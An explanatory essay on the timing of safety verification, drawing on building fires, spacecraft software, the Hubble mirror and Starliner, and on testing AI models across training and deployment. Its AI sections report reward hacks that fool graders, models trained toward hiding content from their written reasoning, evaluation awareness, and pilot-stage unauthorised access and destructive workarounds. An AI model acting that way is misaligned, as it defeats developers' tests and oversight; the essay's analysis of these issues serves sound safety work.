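# When to verify the safety of engineered and AI systems

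## Acceptance tests, latent defects and the stages of a system's life

Safety verification checks whether a system has its safety-relevant properties, the features whose absence could lead to serious harm. For example, a relief valve has to open at the right pressure, a train's brakes have to hold, and an AI model open to the public has to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. Engineers can check for these properties early, while the system is still a set of parts or a half-trained model. They can also test the finished system just before someone takes it over, or keep testing it during limited use. Projects often combine these checks, and people disagree about which kind should count most. Much of the disagreement concerns undiscovered defects and who will be nearby when they are found.

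One example is the fire at One Meridian Plaza, a 38-storey office tower in Philadelphia. Its stairwells had standpipes, vertical water mains to which firefighters connect their hoses. In 1988 contractors converted the standpipes from dry pipes to permanently filled ones fed by pumps. The pumps would have made the pressure at some outlets dangerously high, so floors 13 to 25 got pressure-reducing valves. The official investigation, the U.S. Fire Administration's *Highrise Office Building Fire One Meridian Plaza Philadelphia, Pennsylvania* (1991), found that the installers had set these valves too low. The numbers on the valve stems were index values that had to be converted to pressures, floor by floor, using a printed table. Valves near the fire were set to "80", which gave only 55 to 57 pounds per square inch (psi).

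Nobody needed the valves until the evening of 23 February 1991, when rags soaked in linseed oil caught fire on the 22nd floor. The crews' nozzles needed 100 psi but got only 40 to 45. Pumping harder from the street did not help, because the valves held back the extra pressure. Fire Engineering's *One Meridian Plaza Fire* reports 250 psi at the base of the system, while some streams upstairs reached only six feet. Nearly five hours passed before a technician arrived with the special rod needed to adjust the valves, and by then several floors were burning. Three firefighters died of smoke inhalation on a floor above the fire. Investigators blamed the valves in combination with many other failures, including a power outage, a late alarm call and the lack of sprinklers on most floors, so correct valve settings might not have saved the building.

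The emergency generator failed too. Staff reportedly tested it every week. At the last recorded test, on 30 January, it had trouble starting under load. Mechanics replaced a damaged part and restarted the engine without a load, and it seemed to work. No one tested it under load after that. The investigators did not find the root cause of the failure, so the January fault may or may not have been responsible. But many of the generator's earlier problems had appeared during or just after load tests, which staff ran only occasionally. Starting the engine without a load did not test whether it could power the lighting, a fire pump and several lifts, as the building needed it to do in a fire.

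### Verification, validation and two kinds of test

Engineers call checks like these verification and validation, and both words have narrow meanings in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. As quoted in the textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, the standard defines verification as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence that the requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is the same sort of confirmation, applied to the requirements "for a specific intended use". The standard's notes are more helpful than these definitions. Verification happens in every phase of development, through document reviews, design reviews and tests that compare the phase's output with its objectives. Validation compares the whole safety-related system with its safety requirements, before or after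 installation. IEC 61511, the process industries' own standard, has a very similar pair of definitions, which the engineer Ed Marszal, on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, finds so alike that they are "almost worse than nothing". The IEC 61508 wording comes from the 2010 edition; according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a new edition should appear in early 2027.

*Verification and Validation (V&V)* also points out that neither verification nor validation covers a system that meets its written requirements but fails in circumstances the requirements leave out. Philadelphia came close to being such a case. The fire code required at least 65 psi at the outlet, on the assumption that crews would use wide hoses and plain nozzles. By 1991 most departments had changed to lighter hoses and fog nozzles, which need much more pressure. An inspector who had checked the valves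 against the code's minimum would have found them roughly ten psi short. Resetting them to 65 psi would have satisfied the code but left crews well below the 100 psi they needed.

From here on, verification has a broad sense: any check that yields evidence on whether a system has a stated property.

A qualification test checks whether a design is sound. The result of an acceptance test determines whether a buyer takes over a system, an operator puts it into service or a company releases it. A type of valve can pass every laboratory trial even though one installed on the 20th floor is set wrongly. Qualification can also use up part of a specimen's working life, which is why *MIL-STD-1540D*, a US military standard for space vehicles, treats using a dedicated test article as the least risky choice. The standard relies on acceptance methods to find workmanship faults in the units that will fly.

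Fire departments' paperwork gives an idea of what an acceptance test involves. New York City's *Fire Pump Field Acceptance Test Form A* (2025) has spaces for signatures, for readings at the pump's minimum, rated and peak capacity, and for a further run on emergency power if the pump has a second supply. The San Francisco Fire Department's draft *Acceptance Testing of New High-Rise Sprinkler and Standpipe Systems* (2025) requires testers to record the pressure at every hose valve, once with the pump running and no water flowing and once at 750 gallons a minute. Such readings would have exposed the valve settings in Philadelphia at handover, but the U.S. Fire Administration does not record whether anyone took them. It does describe the American standards that followed the fire, which require an acceptance test of such valves and then a flow test every five years. The five-yearly test is a proof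 test, a periodic test of a standby safety device to reveal faults that normal running would not show.

Acceptance usually comes late in a series of checks. The maker tests components on the bench, then joins them step by step and runs integration tests to see whether they work together. At factory acceptance the buyer watches the assembled system run at the maker's factory, and at site acceptance the buyer checks it again after delivery and installation. Commissioning then gets the system working with its real supplies, settings and neighbouring equipment, and operation follows. The order varies between projects. The first edition of the IEC standard puts overall safety validation after installation and commissioning but before operation. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines validation for the process industries more loosely, allowing it before or after installation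 and in several steps.

No check can catch a defect that does not exist yet. The right setting for a pressure-reducing valve depends on the floor where it is installed, so every valve for One Meridian Plaza could have passed a bench test. FireRescue1 describes a general pattern in which the valves arrive with a factory setting and nobody then sets them properly for the local fire department.

### Four dates in the life of a defect

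A latent defect is a fault that is already present but has not yet shown itself or been found. Safety engineers also speak of covert failures, which in the description from Kenexis stay hidden until a test or a demand exposes them. Four dates describe such a defect well enough for most purposes:

- the date it enters the system;
- the date on which a test could first reveal it;
- the date on which someone is first exposed to it, meaning that a person's safety first depends on the missing property;
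- the date on which someone finds it.

For the Philadelphia valves the first two dates almost coincide. The other two could have come in either order.

| | What happened | With a flow test at handover |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1988: installers set the valves too low | 1988: installers set the valves too low |
| Second | 1988: the pumps can run, so a flow test would show it | 1988: the pumps can run, so a flow test would show it |
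| Third | 23 February 1991: crews connect their hoses (exposure) | 1988: an inspector reads the low pressure (discovery) |
| Fourth | Later that night: the crews trace the trouble to the valves (discovery) | 23 February 1991: crews connect their hoses to valves that someone has long since reset |

In the right-hand column the defect requires a visit from the contractor, while in the left-hand column it contributes to an accident. People exposed to a defect before it is discovered are not always injured, but from then on they depend on luck to avoid injury.

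What counts as exposure depends on the kind of system. Tenants at One Meridian Plaza had worked above and below the faulty valves since 1988, and in a loose sense they bore the risk all that time. But for a device that stands idle, the date that matters is the first real demand, which may come years later or never. For a bridge or a chatbot, exposure begins when the first person uses it.

The dates also separate two kinds of delay. The first lasts from when a defect enters the system until the first possible test, and people can do little during it except invent a better test. The second lasts from then until discovery, when someone could have looked for the defect. At One Meridian Plaza, the second delay lasted more than two years.

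### The stages of an AI model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind today's chatbots. Developers first gather and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples while a training procedure adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, until it encodes a broad base of knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model, and it does not yet follow instructions well.

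During training, developers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in the process. Hardware has no real equivalent, since a half-built pump moves no water. A half-trained model can already answer questions, so testing can start long before training ends. However, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that a benchmark run on an early-stage model before fine-tuning may tell testers little.

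The next stage is post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising others. They typically alternate rounds of post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from post-training.

The next stage is system integration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some of those components are there for safety, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A safety-relevant property may therefore belong to the model or to the software around it, and testing the model alone gives no evidence about the filter.

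Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model before its release to users outside the company. The developer's own staff and systems may use the model well before that release, and this internal deployment can also replace public release. A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and give customers access to the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, in which case it cannot recall them.

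A model keeps changing after release. Customers fine-tune it for their own purposes, and the developer updates it, often by more fine-tuning. Plants and buildings change too, and engineers have two standard tools for managing such changes. In a regression test, they repeat earlier tests after a change to see whether what worked still works. In a change impact analysis, they set out, with reasons, which properties the change could affect, and use this to decide what to test again.

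The distinction between qualification and acceptance only partly applies to AI models. Copies of a model are identical, so testers need not check each one for workmanship faults. But developers cannot qualify a training recipe the way a manufacturer qualifies a valve design, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. They have to test each trained model, and arguably each altered version of it.

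### What testers look for in a model

Some tests measure a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to, such as find a flaw in software or guide a novice through laboratory work. Others measure its tendencies, meaning what it does when left to choose, such as whether it deceives its users or works around a restriction. Still others check whether safeguards hold when a determined person attacks them. The Frontier Model Forum separates these kinds of test. Its guidance covers only capability and leaves tests of safeguards and of alignment (roughly, whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended) to other documents.

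Testers can easily mistake a model's refusal for a lack of capability. When a model declines to answer a question about pathogens, they still do not know whether it could have answered. The capability is what matters if customers later train the refusal away.

The second of the four dates, when a test could first reveal a problem, also differs among capabilities, tendencies and external filters. Testers can begin to measure capability on checkpoints, subject to the reservation about early models. Tests of tendencies are most informative after post-training, which strongly shapes how a model behaves. Testers can't fully test an external filter until it has been built and connected to the model.

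### Three views on when to test

The first view is that developers should test as early as possible, while a defect is easy to correct and few people have been exposed to it. The second is that the decisive test should come just before acceptance, on the finished system in the form people will use. The third is that developers should begin limited use and keep testing, because some defects only appear in real conditions. For AI, this usually means staged deployment, in which the developer releases the system to a small group first and widens the release only as evidence from use comes in.

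Few people hold any of these views in pure form. A developer may use all three kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But time and money are limited, and where to spend them depends on several factual questions.

One question is how much a finite number of tests can show about rare failures. If they show little, a clean result at acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks, and evidence from use becomes more valuable. Another question is whether a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and notes that models now distinguish test settings from real ones more often. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness,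 and it can make both early and late tests less reliable.

When to test a model depends partly on when it could first do harm. Someone who thinks it can do harm only after release can wait for the finished version, but someone who worries about theft of the weights, or about what the model might do during internal deployment, needs to test earlier. The timing also depends on whether safety results still hold after fine-tuning and updates. If they do not, developers have to decide what to test again, and there is a further question of when rules should require them to do so. Finally, it depends on whether an organisation would still stop a release over a failed test at the very end of the schedule, when it has already announced a launch date and spent the money.

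## The case for testing as early as possible

The best-known argument for early testing is that repairs cost less when errors are found early. If an engineer notices a wrong sentence in a specification before anyone has acted on it, only that sentence needs changing. A year later, colleagues may have based hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of manual on it, all of which need changing too. Steve McConnell, who writes on software practice, gave this explanation in 2001, and Robert Glass, another writer in the field, called the idea "really just common sense".

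Early testing also has advantages that do not depend on the cost of repairs. While a design is still on paper, its makers can choose the best correction, but late in a project they are tempted to choose the one that changes as little finished work as possible. And a defect they remove before anyone relies on the system cannot hurt anyone. People often fail to separate these arguments from the one about cost, for which the evidence is weaker than most engineers believe.

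### Where the cost curve comes from

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation in textbooks, articles and blog posts led to Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or his related papers. Boehm drew on large software systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs, GTE and TRW. One of his charts shows the cost of fixing a requirements error rising about fortyfold by acceptance testing. Another shows a hundredfold rise before delivery on large projects and a smaller rise on small ones. Nobody can recheck these figures because the original studies did not publish their data points, and for two of the four studies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

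NASA's *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated how the cost of fixing a requirements error grows in a system of hardware and software resembling a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. If the fix costs 1 unit during the requirements phase, it was estimated to cost 21 to 78 units by integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 units in operation. The paper used three methods: adding costs from the bottom up, breaking down a total, and working downwards from a hypothetical project.

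According to Menzies and colleagues, the NASA study covered five projects. They also report that only one of the nine entries in its table of previous cost factors, Boehm's, rested on real project data, and that four were fictitious examples. This criticism weakens the impression that many independent studies agree, but it does not affect NASA's own estimates.

Page gives a smaller increase, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where the effort to correct an average error often roughly doubled from one phase to the next. That is a factor of about four from coding through system testing to acceptance testing.

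### The search for the effect in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in newer records, from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their work and log every defect, noting the phase in which it entered and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the total time spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects removed, so the result includes the time spent finding defects as well as correcting them.

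For errors in requirements, their figures and NASA's look like this:

| Phase in which someone fixes the error | Stecklein and colleagues: relative cost | Menzies and colleagues: median minutes per defect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12 to 13 |
| Design | 3 to 8 | 9 to 10 |
| Manufacture or coding | 7 to 16 | 10 to 13 |
| Integration and system testing | 21 to 78 | 24 to 33 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | no data |

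Coding errors took only slightly longer to fix, going from 10 minutes in code review to 16 in acceptance testing. The only statistically significant increase was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes each in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing (tests of single pieces of code). Some of the other increases may also be real, since fix times varied so much that the statistical tests could easily have missed a doubling, though they would have been unlikely to miss a fortyfold increase. For requirements errors that remained until system testing, the middle half of fix times spanned 108 minutes.

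The study has limits, most of which its authors point out. The median project had six people and lasted two months. The records stop at delivery, so they don't cover the most expensive part of NASA's curve, and the researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones. The teams were also already following the advice to test early. Under the Team Software Process, developers review their own work and inspect one another's, and these teams had removed 44 per cent of the defects before coding began. The study therefore doesn't show what would have happened to a team that checked nothing until the end.

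### Whether both can be right

The two sets of figures can both be right because they come from different kinds of work. A spacecraft team that discovers a wrong requirement during integration may have to remake a part and repeat the tests that the old part had passed, whereas a team building a web portal edits a file.

Boehm and Menzies and colleagues both studied software, so hardware does not explain the gap between their findings. Project size probably explains some of it. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that, on their large projects, defects found after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, though they did not provide the raw data. Tools have also changed since Boehm first described the effect in 1976, when programmers used punched cards. But on one large project, a missile defence system of about a million lines, the cost of fixes rose only slowly through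 coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to the team dealing with the riskiest parts of the architecture first, which would mean that early checking kept later fixes from becoming much more expensive.

For safety, whether a defect gets fixed matters more than how much work the fix takes. Suppose that every defect takes ten minutes to fix at any stage, and that each check catches half of the defects that reach it. (Boehm and a colleague wrote in 2001 that peer reviews can catch over half.) Out of 1,000 defects, a single check before release leaves 500. Adding two earlier checks of the same quality leaves 125. The early checks remove three-quarters of the defects that would otherwise have reached users, even though fixing a defect early saves no time. Real checks will do worse, since reviewers often overlook the same kinds of defects. Still, early checks help as long as they catch some defects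 that the last one would miss.

To settle the dispute about cost, researchers would need records from large projects that combine hardware and software. They would have to track each defect past delivery and record when it entered, when someone found it, how serious it was and the full cost of the repair, including scrapped parts, repeated tests and delay. Even then, comparing the costs of early and late repairs could mislead, because defects that surface late are probably subtler and might have cost more to fix at any time. A fairer experiment would plant known faults of the same kind in several projects and randomly assign the stage at which checkers look for each one. None of the studies above has data like that.

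### Errors that flew on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's flight software provides better evidence on defect survival, because NASA tracked its defects for decades. Each new version added to a core of about 450,000 lines. From 1988 a separate contractor checked the developers' work, starting with the requirements. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, analysed the contractor's reports. Of the more serious reports, 80 required a change to the software, and 47 of these came before the developers handed the version over to NASA. Thirteen of the 80 concerned problems that could have endangered the crew or the mission, and five of those thirteen came after the handover, which was usually more than a year before launch.

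The most serious class of error could cause an explosion or loss of control. Seventeen such errors had reached released versions, and ten of them had flown. Nine of the ten flew before the contractor started work in 1988, and the other flew later in code that never ran.

Zelkowitz and Rus also note that a report stayed open for an average of 284 days after someone had found the problem. This was partly because NASA chose to leave harmless errors alone until it had to change that part of the code anyway, since any change might introduce a new error. So an error found early does not always need to be fixed early.

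Some defects in the Space Shuttle's primary software stayed hidden for years. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), by a former verifier of that software, describes seven errors that could have killed a crew and that were present on at least one flight or launch attempt. Astronauts training in a simulator encountered one of them five months after the first flight in April 1981, when all the primary computers froze. Three others had also been present since the first flight but were found only in 1986 or 1988, after 24 missions according to Orr's list.

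One of these three was a wrong starting value in the guidance software, which set the number of previously working engines to 0 instead of 3. If an engine had failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, the software would not have raised the power of the other two to compensate. Orr puts the odds of this at around 1 in 100,000. Staff at McDonnell Douglas found the error in April 1988 by reading the code.

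Someone could have read the same code in 1981, so nearly all of the delay came after a check could have revealed the problem. Testers found ten of the 17 released errors by running the software on the ground, and analysts found the other seven without running it, so none needed a flight to expose it. In that sense the Shuttle supports early testing. But early checks had also failed. After the simulator incident, the developers audited the software for similar faults, and Orr attributes one that remained to human error in that audit. Computer time was also limited. Before the first flight, Orr had three hours each weekend for a test that took 18, so a single run took six or seven weeks.

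Five of the seven errors surfaced between the Challenger accident in January 1986 and the next flight in September 1988, while the developers were searching the software for this kind of problem. Zelkowitz and Rus credit the independent contractor with much of the improvement after 1988, but that search probably contributed too, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Simple errors in the last test

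A team that leaves errors to the end also uses up final testing time on them. *Coping with Verification in Complex Engineered Product Development* (Skreddernes, Haugen and Haskins, 2023) studies a large Norwegian technology company whose new products can take 8 to 16 years to develop. The company's acceptance tests run on a few rigs that connect real hardware to simulated or recorded inputs. The rigs are slow and expensive, and specialists have to analyse the results by hand.

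When time was short, teams sometimes skipped integration testing and sent software straight from the programmers to these rigs. The acceptance testers then spent their time on simple mistakes and had less time for the checks the rigs were meant for. Much of the test data went unread. The researchers based this on observation, interviews and a survey that 14 engineers answered, and they give no defect counts or costs. But the problem is plausible, and measuring repair times would not reveal it, because an error that takes ten minutes to fix on the rig may still displace a test that nobody can do anywhere else.

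### Checking an AI model before it is finished

An AI developer can start checking before there is a model to test. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on training environments, each with a task and a program that scores the attempt. If the scoring is faulty, training can reinforce bad behaviour. For example, a model asked to write a program may pass the tests by copying the expected answers into its code. Training then reinforces this behaviour, which researchers call a reward hack.

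Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the environments for its model Claude Mythos Preview before training on them. The company looked for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the scoring, and it found and fixed many faults. It also missed some and trained on them, as the model's behaviour during training showed, and it has not measured what share of faults the review catches. A separate check for environments that might encourage a model to seek power found nothing worrying.

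The company monitors training as well, in case the review misses something. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of the monitoring system flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough to count as a severe problem. It did not reliably catch one hack in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

The argument for removing a defect before anyone builds on it is especially strong for training environments. A developer who corrects a faulty environment after training still has a model with the habit it taught, and has to train the habit out or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Some effects may also carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. That chain goes back to models whose training had given them some incentive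 to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning.

A technical error let the scoring program see Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. Developers generally try to avoid this, because a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out of it. The same error had affected two previous models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

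Developers can also forecast a model's capabilities before they train it. They train a series of small models, measure how badly each one predicts text, and fit a curve. The prediction error usually falls smoothly as computing power grows, roughly as

L = E + A / C^k

where L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and E, A and k are numbers fitted to the small models. Putting the planned value of C into the formula gives an estimate for the large model, which can help the developer decide in advance how much security and testing to prepare.

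It is much harder to predict a dangerous ability from a model's prediction error. If a task has ten independent steps that must all go right, raising a model's success at each step from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent raises its success at the whole task from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Testers who tried only the whole task would see almost no success and then a sudden jump. Measuring the steps would give them some warning, but only if they knew what the steps were, and for a new kind of danger they may not.

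Once training begins, testers can run the same tests on successive checkpoints and compare the scores with the forecast. The developer can decide beforehand at what score it will pause, tighten security or begin fuller tests. Early warning from these tests matters more if staff will use the model before its release.

### What an early checkpoint may lack

Critics of checkpoint testing object that a checkpoint may lack abilities that appear later in training, or behaviors that come from post-training. A clean result could then wrongly reassure a developer about the model people will use.

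Mythos Preview gives this objection some support. During training, Anthropic had noticed reward hacking that loosely resembled the later trouble, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. The company did not know the level of risk when it first gave the model to its own staff. Early versions showed their most worrying behaviour in complex settings during that pilot use, rather than in the company's test suite.

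A defender of early testing can accept all of this. Early tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a checkpoint can already help with something dangerous, the finished model probably can too, and the developer has time to respond. If the checkpoint can't, the developer has learned little and has to test again later. Testers can make early results more informative by first fine-tuning the checkpoint briefly, so that it at least follows instructions, and by measuring the separate steps of a dangerous task. The pilot also came early enough for Anthropic to add training environments that penalised behaviour such as gaining unauthorised access and using destructive ways round an obstacle.

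False alarms are a more practical worry, because later training might have removed a bad habit that an early test finds. How much harm they do depends on the developer's response, since pausing training for weeks is much more disruptive than running an extra test.

Early testing of AI models has another drawback, which engineers testing valves don't face because a valve can't learn the test. If developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes a particular evaluation, the model may still behave badly elsewhere, and they can no longer learn much from the evaluation. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping its audits and monitoring out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, the company builds a separate, simple test that recreates it and uses that test to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy come from a third set of situations. The company judges the remaining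 risk to be low. A developer that uses early results to change the training needs to hold back other tests for the finished model.

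## The case for testing the finished system as it will be used

Some defects exist only once the parts of a system are combined. Two components can each meet their specifications and still fail when used together, because one misreads a signal from the other or overheats next to it. No test of either component alone will find such a fault. This is the main reason for saving the decisive test until the system is complete.

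Testing the whole system can also catch mistakes in earlier tests. When engineers test a part by itself, they need a stand-in for the rest of the system, such as a gauge, a simulator or a written specification. If the stand-in is wrong, a faulty part can pass.

### Acceptance tests for spacecraft and process plants

Under *MIL-STD-1540D*, makers of military spacecraft choose acceptance checks for each level of assembly. They look for bad workmanship, weak parts that would fail early in service, and faults that come from joining the parts, including unexpected interactions. They should test at a lower level when the next level up would not give them the data they need, or when a failure at that higher level could damage other equipment or hurt someone. SMC-S-016, a later standard for US military space vehicles, keeps the same general approach.

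The process industries have their own version of this practice. IEC 61511 covers safety systems made up of sensors, a controller and devices such as valves, which together shut a plant down when something goes wrong. The usual tests in the two fields look like this:

| Test | What the testers do | What it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft: vibration and noise | Shake the vehicle and expose it to noise as loud as a launch | Loose fastenings, weak joints |
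| Spacecraft: thermal vacuum | Run it hot and cold in a chamber without air | Parts that overheat when no air carries the heat away, or that fail in the cold |
| Spacecraft: functional test | Operate it before and after the other tests | Damage from those tests |
| Plant: factory acceptance | Run the controller and its program on simulated signals | Errors in the program's logic |
| Plant: site acceptance | Trigger the installed sensors and watch the real valves | Crossed wires, wrong settings, valves that stick |

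The on-site tests in IEC 61511 also cover plant startup and shutdown, loss of electricity or compressed air, and interference from the plant's ordinary control system. A factory test can simulate some of these conditions, but it can't show whether the installers connected the right cable.

NASA engineers have a rule for the finished vehicle, "test like you fly". They put the real hardware and software through the mission's events in order, using the commands that controllers will send. When they can't reproduce a condition, such as weightlessness, they try to work out what the test misses and check it another way. NASA and its contractors have not always followed the rule, and two of the exceptions led to detailed investigations.

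### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990, and within two months its operators knew they could not focus it. Nobody's safety depended on the focus, but the mistake that caused the problem can also occur in safety tests.

Perkin-Elmer, the contractor, had polished the telescope's 2.4-metre main mirror in cycles. Opticians reflected light off the surface, compared the result with a reference pattern and polished away the differences. The pattern came from a device called a reflective null corrector, made of two small mirrors and a lens. With the device in place, a mirror of the right shape looks like a simple sphere, which is much easier to check.

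The lens in this device was 1.3 millimetres out of place, although the design allowed an error of only 0.01 millimetres. Many of the records are missing, but NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) reconstructs what probably happened. To position the lens, technicians bounced a beam of light off the end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole on the end of the rod helped them centre the beam. Some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away around the hole, and the beam seems to have bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The adjusting screws then did not reach far enough, so someone added spacers.

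Perkin-Elmer polished the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror until it matched the reference pattern more closely than the contract required. But the mirror was too flat towards the edge, with an error ten times the tolerance. In orbit, the telescope spread 70 per cent of a star's light over a circle seven times as wide as intended.

Two other instruments had shown the error. One, the inverse null corrector, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, so the main device should have found no error when technicians placed the two together, but it found one each time. The other, a null corrector made only of lenses, showed the fault in the mirror itself in 1981. Perkin-Elmer's optical staff considered both instruments less precise than the main device and blamed them for the discrepancies. NASA's investigators later found that the first was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength of light and the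 second to 0.02. The mirror was wrong by about 0.4 of a wavelength, so both were easily accurate enough to detect the error.

Supporters of early testing can fairly cite this evidence, because tests of an unfinished telescope revealed the flaw nine years before launch. The flaw was also in a single part, so it didn't arise only after assembly. But a test of the whole telescope would not have relied on the null corrector, and a blurred image from the complete instrument would have been harder to explain away.

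No one ran such a test at full accuracy because it would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly. It would have needed a flat mirror as large as the main one, and a still larger curved mirror to check the flat one. A much cruder test could have exposed an error this large, but managers saw no point in a less accurate test because they believed that both of the telescope's mirrors had beaten their specifications. An advisory group suggested simple checks for a gross mistake, but nobody acted on the suggestion.

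The assembled telescope went through one optical test, which used an opening only 0.3 metres wide. The testers used the data to confirm where the telescope focused and did not analyse it further. The investigators thought that careful analysis might have revealed the bad mirror, even though the telescope was lying on its side and gravity was bending it.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital flight, on 20 December 2019, had no one on board. The capsule was supposed to take the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown. Instead it read the rocket's clock hours earlier, before the rocket had set the correct launch time, so its own mission clock was about 11 hours ahead.

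The error had no effect during the ascent. Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2020) explain in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* that Starliner relied directly on that clock for only one event, the engine burn that puts the capsule into a stable orbit after it leaves the rocket. When the burn was due, the software calculated that it should have happened hours earlier and skipped it. Controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn, but a poor radio link delayed the commands, and the capsule fired its engines while pointing in an inefficient direction. It reached a safe orbit with too little propellant left to dock with the station, and landed two days later.

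Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, had run joint simulations of their software that ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. The burn was due soon afterwards, about half an hour after lift-off. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told reporters that running the simulation a number of minutes longer would have exposed the fault. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, his engineers had divided the mission into chunks and tested each separately because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours.

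The fault could stay hidden because of how they divided the mission. The clock picked up the wrong time in one chunk, where nothing depended on it, and the burn that did depend on it came in another. A simulation that starts after separation needs a starting value for the clock, and if the testers supply a correct one, the burn happens on time. Both chunks can then pass however many times anyone runs them, because the error is in the clock value carried from one to the next.

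After the missed burn, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second fault while the capsule was still in orbit. Before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, the section that carries most of its engines. The module's propulsion controller had the wrong table of thrusters and valves for this manoeuvre, so the module could have struck the crew capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing had tested this software with an emulator, a simulated controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for engine tests. The emulator was wrong too, so the test passed. Once the real controller was back in the laboratory, engineers reproduced the fault and sent up a correction in time. The controller's design came from another programme, and software reused from an older rocket had also destroyed the first Ariane 5 in 1996.

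NASA reported that the joint team reviewing Boeing's Starliner Orbital Flight Test asked for simulators similar enough to the real craft to reveal problems like those in the test. *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (NASASpaceflight, 2020) reports 80 final recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. One recommendation was to run an end-to-end test before every flight. Boeing completed the first full rehearsal in 2021, and SciTechDaily quotes the new programme manager as "very confident in the software" afterwards.

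Starliner's next serious problem was in its hardware. When it first carried astronauts, in June 2024, five of its small thrusters failed on the way to the station, and it could dock only after four had recovered. A mission planned for 8 to 14 days lasted 93, and NASA has since declared it a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious class. Engineers who tried to reproduce the failure on the ground could not reach the temperatures seen in flight. SpaceNews reported at the time that they suspected the housings around the thrusters held more heat than expected. If so, this was a defect of the assembled craft, and a rehearsal in a software laboratory could not have found it. However, according to The Space Review's account of the official report, tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, and NASA had accepted the risk. Better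 end-to-end testing would not have changed that decision, because NASA already knew about the problem.

### Testing the version that people will use

Testers can also run a thorough test on the wrong version. A panel of experts found this problem in a US Navy command system in the 1990s (National Research Council, *Testing Software-Intensive Systems*, 1998). The system had about 40 components, each with its own upgrades, and upgrading any one could disrupt its interactions with the other 39. The Navy kept poor track of which versions it had combined, and the systems it tested differed materially from the ones it sent to its ships. The panel concluded that a test is informative only if the tested system is essentially identical to the one in service.

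The panel also recommended choosing tests according to how people will use the system. Testers estimate how often each kind of input will occur and draw their test cases in those proportions, so the failures they find are the ones users would meet most often. They group critical but rarely used features separately for special attention. Starliner's orbital burn would belong in that group, since it happens once in a mission and everything afterwards depends on it. The panel wanted this testing to begin during development, so its advice supports both early and late testing.

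For an AI product, the finished system includes the filters around the model and any tools it can use, such as web search or email. It also includes settings, such as how long the model can reason before answering, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

Any component of a system can change what the system does, and so can a combination of components. Suppose a filter checks every answer before the user sees it, and it works well in testing. If someone then connects an email tool, the model can send text that never passes through the filter, even though the model and the filter both work exactly as before. Testers will find this gap only if they test the model and filter together with the tool.

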